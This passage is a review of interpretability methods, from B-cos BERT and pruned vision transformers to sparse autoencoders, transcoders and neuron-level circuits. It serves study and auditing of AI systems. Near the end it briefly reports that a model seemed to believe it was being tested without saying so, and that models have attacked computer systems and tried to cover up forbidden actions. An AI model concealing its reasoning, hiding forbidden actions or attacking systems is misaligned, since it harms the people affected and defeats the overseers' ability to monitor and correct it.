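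| Task | Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method on B-cos BERT | Built-in B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

B-cos BERT's built-in explanations beat the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points. But this compares explanations of two different models, and B-cos BERT may be more sensitive to masked words. When both methods explain B-cos BERT, the average advantage is 8.7 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the built-in explanations add.

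Another test joined texts from different classes and measured how much of the explanation for each class fell on the text from that class. The built-in B-cos explanations scored highest on news topics and hate speech, but a post-hoc method on ordinary BERT scored 71.3% on film reviews, against 70.3% for B-cos. Five students with backgrounds in computer science or computational linguistics also rated explanations from the news and hate-speech tasks. They agreed more with the B-cos explanations than with those of three post-hoc methods, and found the B-cos ones easier to understand.

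The best value of B was lower for text, where Wang and colleagues used 1.5, than for images, where Arya and colleagues had used 2. On hate speech, higher values left so few words with a noticeable score that the explanations ranked the others poorly. Higher values also made the model more biased. People had labelled 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" as hate speech. Ordinary BERT predicted hate speech for 53% of these examples, and B-cos BERT did so for 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. Copying the setting from an image classifier could have made both the explanations and the predictions worse.

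These results show a gain in one kind of explanation, a score for each word. They don't show whether the neurons inside B-cos BERT became easier to label, as some neurons in the B-cos image classifiers seemed to be.

### Sparse weights in vision transformers

Language models trained with most weights at zero had much smaller circuits than dense ones. If deleting weights from a trained vision transformer had the same effect, engineers could get simpler models without the enormous amount of compute that sparse training requires. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang tested weight deletion on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs.

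Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights using several methods. One of them, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation. Pruned models need finetuning to recover their accuracy, and finetuning alone could change how readable a model is, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same finetuning.

This control made a large difference for neurons. For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in the last block and measured how well each separated images of that class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in a finetuned model that kept all its weights, and 0.791 in a finetuned model with 70% of its weights removed. Finetuning had therefore caused the decline, and pruning slightly reduced it.

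The weights did become more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Zhang measured how much more cleanly they split than randomly shuffled weights. The difference was 0.27 in both the original model and the finetuned control, 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after removing 90%.

To find out whether the computation also became simpler, Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class, such as "American alligator". The search resembled the one that Gao and colleagues used for language models, with three precautions:

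- The circuit had to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. A circuit trained on the correct labels could score well by following rules that the model doesn't use.
- LayerNorm could not amplify the nodes that remained. Zhang calls this restriction the LayerNorm clamp.
- The circuits being compared had to reproduce their models equally well. Otherwise one could look smaller merely because it was less faithful. Zhang trimmed each class's circuits until they all matched their models as well as the least faithful one did.

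The clamp addresses a problem Drori found in language models, where normalisation let one node replace several that pruning had removed. With the clamp, each LayerNorm divides by the full model's standard deviation whenever removing nodes would make the standard deviation smaller, so the contributions of the remaining nodes no longer grow. Switching the clamp off harmed circuits from the original model more than circuits from the models with 90% of their weights removed, which would have made the models with fewer weights look simpler than they were.

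Under these conditions, circuits in the original model contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, compared with 15.6–15.9% in the four models pruned with Wanda. A separate comparison with the finetuned control suggests that finetuning added 0.24 percentage points and removing 70% of the weights added another 0.58. These increases are tiny, but none of the settings Zhang tried clearly made the circuits smaller.

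The pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%. But pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. The 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues reported may likewise reflect a smaller number of weights in the whole model.

Another test suggests that Zhang's circuits contained the weights the classes depended on. When Zhang removed 70% of the network's weights without finetuning, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the deleted weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, compared with at most 42% when Zhang restored the same number of weights elsewhere.

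The study is good evidence against pruning as a shortcut, but it doesn't directly test the method of Gao and colleagues. Zhang pruned models that had already learned with all their weights, rather than training any with sparse weights from the start. Zhang suggests that a network trained with limited connections may organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes connections from a network that is already organised. Zhang notes that training the same vision transformer with sparse weights would test this explanation. The pruned models were also less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, whose sparsest language models kept only one weight in 1,000.

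### Adding explanations by adding weights

The work on ProtoPFormer and B-cos networks applies a training procedure to a new network. Training one network to produce explanations of its own predictions, then copying that ability into others, would take less computation. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, using copies of CLIP's vision transformer.

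CLIP can classify an image by comparing its class token with vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Yoshikawa and colleagues compared each of the 49 patch vectors with the same phrase vectors, which gives every patch a score for every class. These scores are poor explanations in an ordinary CLIP model, so the team finetuned two copies on ImageNet. They trained one only to classify images and the other to also give each patch a score close to its importance, as estimated by SHAP. SHAP is a post-hoc method that hides different combinations of patches and records how the output changes.

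The difference between the weights of these two copies is the "explainability vector". The team added 70% of it to a third copy that had learned another task, such as recognising traffic signs:

new weights = traffic-sign weights + 0.7 × (weights with explanations − weights without)

If one weight is 0.5 without explanation training and 0.6 with it, the corresponding weight in the traffic-sign model rises by 0.07. The traffic-sign model then gets no further training. The table shows averages over ten tasks. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of patches agrees with SHAP's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

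| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned for the task only | 89.0% | −0.145 |
| The same model plus the explainability vector | 88.6% | 0.200 |
| Finetuned for the task and its explanations | 90.9% | 0.242 |

The vector gave most of the improvement that direct training on explanations would have given, with almost no loss of accuracy. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

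However, part of the improvement is generic. When Yoshikawa and colleagues made a vector from explanations shuffled between images, it still achieved 96% of the gain in rank correlation, but only 57% of the gain in picking the single most important patch. The vector therefore seems to contain both a general pattern for scoring patches and some ability to find the ones that matter in a particular image.

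Another experiment supports this reading. The team placed a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing in the same image, then added one vector to a model that identified digits and to another that identified clothes. In the digit model, 57% of the top patches fell on the digit, compared with 15% expected by chance. In the clothing model, 92% fell on the clothing, compared with 22% by chance. So the explanations depended on the task, although many of the digit model's top patches still fell on the clothing.

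This is only a modest form of deep explanation. Training changes the model's weights, but the model computes its answer from the class token without using the patch scores, so the scores could be wrong without affecting the answer. Still, in 36 of 40 comparisons, hiding the highlighted patches changed the model's predictions about as much as hiding those SHAP chose for the same model, or more, so the scores were usually informative.

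The experiment moved a trained part between tasks, not between architectures. All the copies started from the same CLIP weights and kept the same final comparison with phrases, so each weight had an obvious counterpart in the other copies. Networks with different layers have no such counterparts, so their weights can't be meaningfully added, and the same problem can arise between separate training runs of one design. Yoshikawa and colleagues state that their method doesn't directly cover convolutional networks, vision transformers pretrained in other ways, or classifiers with a newly trained final layer. It also covers only patch scores, not explanations based on concepts or prototypes. Gao and colleagues' bridges can connect models with different weights, but each bridge has to be trained for one particular pair.

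### Moving a separate explainer

A trained part is easier to reuse if it never accesses the network's weights or activations. In Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues' *Learn to Rank* (2026), a separate network takes a photograph and a class name and predicts which pixels matter to a classifier. It learns from how the classifier's output changes when the training code hides or reveals the pixels the separate network ranked highest. The classifier never changes, so this is post-hoc explanation.

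Schinagl and colleagues trained one explainer for each of two vision transformer classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and then swapped the explainers. The classifiers differ mainly in patch size, 16 or 32 pixels across. The score is the classifier's average confidence as the most important pixels are added to a blank image, minus its average confidence as they are removed from the original, so higher is better.

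| Classifier | Its own explainer | The other classifier's explainer | The other explainer after three adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 |

The swap reduced the scores by 9% and 6%. Adjusting the explainer to the new classifier with three small training steps per image more than made up for the loss, but those steps also help an explainer that hasn't been moved. In a nearly identical test, ViT-B/16's own explainer reached 0.756 after three steps, so the moved one was still slightly worse. On a second measure, which also depends on the size of the importance scores, the moved explainer still scored 9% lower on ViT-B/16 after adjustment than the original did without it.

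The explainer probably transfers so well because two good classifiers rely on similar evidence for an image that both classify correctly, and the test used only correctly classified images. This similarity also makes the explainer less useful for finding what is unusual about the new model. Schinagl and colleagues finetuned a copy of ViT-B/16 on photographs in which a small white circle accompanied every pair of sunglasses. Accuracy on such photographs rose to 100%. The explainer trained on the original model highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, and began to highlight the circle only as the team adjusted it to the new model. Without those adjustments, a user would have seen a sensible explanation that left out the model's reliance on the circle.

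Schinagl and colleagues trained a new explainer for ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, without changing the procedure. It scored 0.417, compared with 0.352 for Grad-CAM. That is evidence that the procedure and its benefit transfer across architecture families. However, the team did not move a trained explainer between a transformer and a convolutional network, and they list the need to retrain for each new classifier as a limitation.

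### Successes, partial successes and failures

| Outcome | Attempt | What transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Success | B-cos layers, from convolutional networks to vision transformers | The procedure and the gain, with similar accuracy |
| Success | B-cos layers, from image classifiers to text classifiers | The procedure and the gain in word scores, with accuracy about 1–4 points lower |
| Success, but post-hoc | Training a separate explainer for a convolutional network as well as for transformers | The procedure and the gain, but not the trained explainer |
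| Partial success | ProtoPFormer, from convolutional networks to vision transformers | Some of the gain, through a new procedure and without prototypes taken from real patches |
| Partial success | Adding an explainability vector to other CLIP models | A trained part, between tasks but not between architectures |
| Partial success, but post-hoc | Swapping explainers between two vision transformers | A trained part, with a 6–9% lower score before adjustment |
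| Failure | Unchanged ProtoPNet on vision transformers | The procedure, but not the gain, because prototypes matched the background |
| Failure | Pruning trained vision transformers to get simpler circuits | No gain from this cheaper procedure, while sparse training remains untested there |

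## Changing the network compared with explaining it after training

Post-hoc explanation can start as soon as a model exists, whereas researchers who adapted prototypes and B-cos layers to transformers needed new designs and new training before they could explain any predictions. The main reason to change the network anyway is that post-hoc methods usually can't guarantee that the network uses what they describe.

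### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), who helped to develop ProtoPNet and concept whitening, makes the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She treats an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to copy most of a black box's behaviour. If the copy were perfect, people could use it and discard the original. An imperfect copy must be wrong for some inputs, and users generally don't know which ones.

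A copy can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. A tool that used only age and criminal history, in a nonlinear way, might have produced the same pattern, so Rudin considers ProPublica's conclusion unjustified.

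This argument is convincing against methods like LIME, which fit a substitute model, but weaker against methods that read values from the network itself. HiResCAM, for example, exactly identifies the regions that raised the score in many convolutional networks, without requiring them to be redesigned. Rudin objects that heat maps leave out too much. For one picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, so they couldn't explain why the network gave one answer rather than the other.

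Changing the network can guarantee which variables it uses, but the explanation may still mislead people if they misunderstand what those variables encode. For example, ProtoPNet computes its answer from its prototypes, but users couldn't see that some prototypes depended on traces of image compression.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

If explainable networks were always less accurate, many people would settle for the weaker guarantee of explaining a network after training. DARPA's call for proposals illustrated this assumed trade-off with a chart where accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth and points out that DARPA drew the chart without data or units. It's also unclear what experiment could produce such a curve. Comparing a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network, for example, would mostly measure 34 years of progress in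 machine learning.

Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Models the team could understand helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data was produced, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models performed just as well.

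Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields. When data are limited, many models are usually about equally accurate, and Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand.

The experiments on image classifiers mostly support Rudin. Concept whitening changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the improved prototype networks of Huang and colleagues beat ordinary ones. Language models are a harder case, since training with parity bottlenecks or weight sparsity takes many times as much compute. The Rashomon argument suggests that a readable model with the same accuracy exists, but it doesn't help much here because, as Rudin accepts, such models may be hard to find. Rudin's best evidence also comes from tables whose columns are already meaningful,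 such as age or number of arrests, and raw text has no such columns.

### Sparse autoencoders that barely beat random ones

Rudin wrote before sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for explaining language models, but they also have the problem of imperfect copies. Inserting even one into a model makes its predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024) points out in a forum thread, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions worse still.

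A more basic doubt is whether the features an autoencoder finds are the model's own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the failure depends on both the autoencoder's design and the data.

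For real language models nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones:

- In one version, the direction of each feature stayed fixed at a random value.
- In another, the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random, and training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
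- In the third, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more.

If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, the handicapped versions should do much worse. They didn't:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Handicapped autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
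| How well single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely edits to features change the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third handicap is milder than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, and in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to it. The handicapped autoencoders could therefore learn quite a lot. Still, the results show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

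Some redesigned networks have this problem too, because researchers judge them by similar tests. For example, Mack and colleagues used automated descriptions to compare their parity features with autoencoder features. However, the parity features are at least certain to be part of the computation.

### Transcoders that skip a step

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates what an MLP layer does to its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Researchers use both kinds of transcoder to trace the model's circuits, so it matters whether a transcoder computes its output by the same steps as the model.

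*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a cross-layer transcoder on a small model that computes a known logical function in several steps. The transcoder could reproduce the model's behaviour while replacing the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this substitution.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps. A neuron in layer 1 combines "Dallas" and "state" into "Texas", and a neuron in layer 2 combines "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". An accurate copy needs two active features for this question. A cross-layer transcoder can manage with one, which responds to "Dallas", "state" and "capital" together and adds "Texas" to layer 1's output and "Austin" to layer 2's. (Another feature would supply "Texas" alone when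 the question isn't about a capital.)

The outputs are the same at both layers, and the penalty is lower because fewer features are active. But someone reading the resulting circuit would conclude that the model had memorised the answer. They would also expect the model to keep outputting "Austin" if they removed "Texas", when the answer would actually disappear.

The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, so at least one account must be misleading. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder if its output responds to small input changes differently from the original layer's output. This should make the transcoder more faithful, though it would still be a copy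 of the layer.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

These failures are an argument against learned copies of a model, but not necessarily for changing the model, since researchers can also study the neurons it already has. Most had avoided this because they expected a circuit of ordinary neurons to be far too large.

Arora and colleagues tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B with a task about grammar, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Some sentences were harder, with another noun between the subject and its verb. The procedure had three steps:

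1. They ran the model on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural.
2. They scored each neuron by how much its activation differed within a pair, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the activation affected the choice of verb.
3. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activation, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

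A faithfulness of 100% means that the remaining neurons favour the right verb, on average, as strongly as the full model does. The researchers also removed only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (counting each neuron separately for every token) came close to a perfect result on both tests. They did about as well as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

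Two changes of method explain why earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse. The first was to use the neurons' activations instead of the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Unlike that vector, the activations have a privileged basis, and using them made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better estimate of each neuron's effect. For a given sentence, the method holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their actual values, which makes the rest of the calculation much easier to trace. B-cos networks have a similar trick built in.

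The researchers also traced the question about Dallas in the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly clear descriptions, which formed groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For more than half of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital. Earlier work at Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder, so transcoders don't always skip the middle step.

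This is good evidence that ordinary models have compact circuits for some tasks. Three things limit what it says about readability:

- The count leaves out connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. The quotation-mark circuit in a weight-sparse model has nine.
- A person chose the 23 clear neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.
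- The faithfulness score is an average, and averages can hide mistakes. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 2 in each of four sentences. A circuit that favours it by 1.5 every time scores 75%. A circuit with values of 5, 5, −1 and −1 scores 100%, although it picks the wrong verb half the time.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which a circuit scored higher on faithfulness than another of the same size that reproduced the model's behaviour better. In small models whose mechanism the researchers knew, such a circuit sometimes outscored the true one. A match between circuit and model on a single text is even weaker evidence, because two very different functions can happen to agree at one point, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out.

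### How much this weakens the motive for redesign

Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU because most neurons in ordinary language models seemed unreadable. That reason is weaker now. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure, while a recent estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. The two figures come from different models and methods, but better tools probably explain part of the difference.

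The newer descriptions also do well on some demanding tests. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model only the description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. They also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that their method could have repaired. So a short description captures much, but not all, of what these neurons do.

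Architecture may be part of the reason. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent designs make activations sparser, for example by sending each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. Engineers chose these designs for performance, but the designs may also make neurons easier to read. Cammarata's image classifiers are the clearest case, as they stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

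Other reasons for changing the network still hold. Ordinary neurons have far more connections than neurons in weight-sparse models, and they don't provide a list of named concepts that a doctor can check and correct. But anyone proposing a redesign to make units readable should now compare it with the neurons of an ordinary model, because beating a sparse autoencoder no longer shows that the redesign was necessary.

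### Auditing a model that already exists

The practical case for explaining a network without changing it is strongest when someone needs to understand a particular model. Retraining it with readable layers would produce a different model, which might not share the behaviour under investigation. Retraining would also take far more computation than explaining the existing model. For example, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single chip to train an autoencoder for one layer of a two-billion-parameter model.

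Leo Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse models, calls having to train a new, interpretable model "a downside of our approach" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He says the team accepts this because the circuits come out so clean.

Post-hoc methods have already been useful in audits. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. These translations can get details wrong, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Shone and Dunlap used ordinary neurons to find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

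For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to make AI safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

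These decisions show what two leading teams find useful now. They aren't evidence about whether redesigned networks are easier to explain, because an urgent investigation would have to use the existing model either way. They also don't show that post-hoc tools are good enough. Lindsey writes that improving and evaluating tools that inspect a model's activations has become more urgent.

The claim that each architecture needs its own redesign is a weaker argument for post-hoc methods. Prototype networks did need a new design for transformers, but B-cos layers needed much less adaptation. Many post-hoc tools have the same limitation. Sparse autoencoders usually need training for every model and layer, and the method of Arora and colleagues has specific rules for attention and normalisation, so an architecture with different parts would need additional rules. However, repeating a post-hoc method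 usually takes far fewer resources than repeating a redesign.

### Building a new model

For someone who is about to train a model anyway, the redesign is the only added burden, and it can be small for image classifiers. If experts already record the relevant concepts, as radiologists do for arthritis, a concept bottleneck lets them correct the model's mistakes, which a heat map does not. If users mainly want to know which pixels mattered, a B-cos network can show them exactly, with a loss of about one or two points of accuracy and sometimes no loss.

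A deep network may be unnecessary for important decisions based on tables of data. Rudin cites a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that governments could require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see whether the black box is any more accurate.

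The same comparison would be useful for language models, but redesigning them often sacrifices more performance and explains less. Steerling-8B offers named concepts at its last step, but it has no ordinary counterpart against which to measure their effect on performance. Bilinear layers reduce performance much less, but finding meaningful directions in them still requires other methods. A developer who wants a leading language model therefore has little reason yet to accept a large loss of performance for readability. Choosing the more readable of two designs that perform equally well would be easier to justify, and Cammarata's results suggest that such choices can matter.

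### Studying small models

Extra compute matters least in research on small models, where even a 100-fold increase may be practical. The best evidence for weight sparsity also comes from small models, in which Gao and colleagues traced a circuit through its individual connections and used it to predict the model's mistakes. It is still uncertain whether large models use the same mechanisms.

Small models can also help researchers improve post-hoc methods. Researchers found the transcoder's shortcut only because they knew what the small model computed, and Korznikov and colleagues could count the missing features only because they had created them. In a large language model, both tools would have seemed to work. Weight-sparse models could provide more realistic test cases, since their circuits are learned from data instead of built by hand. But Drori's results show that pruning can find false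 circuits in these models too, so researchers would first have to confirm each circuit on the unpruned model.
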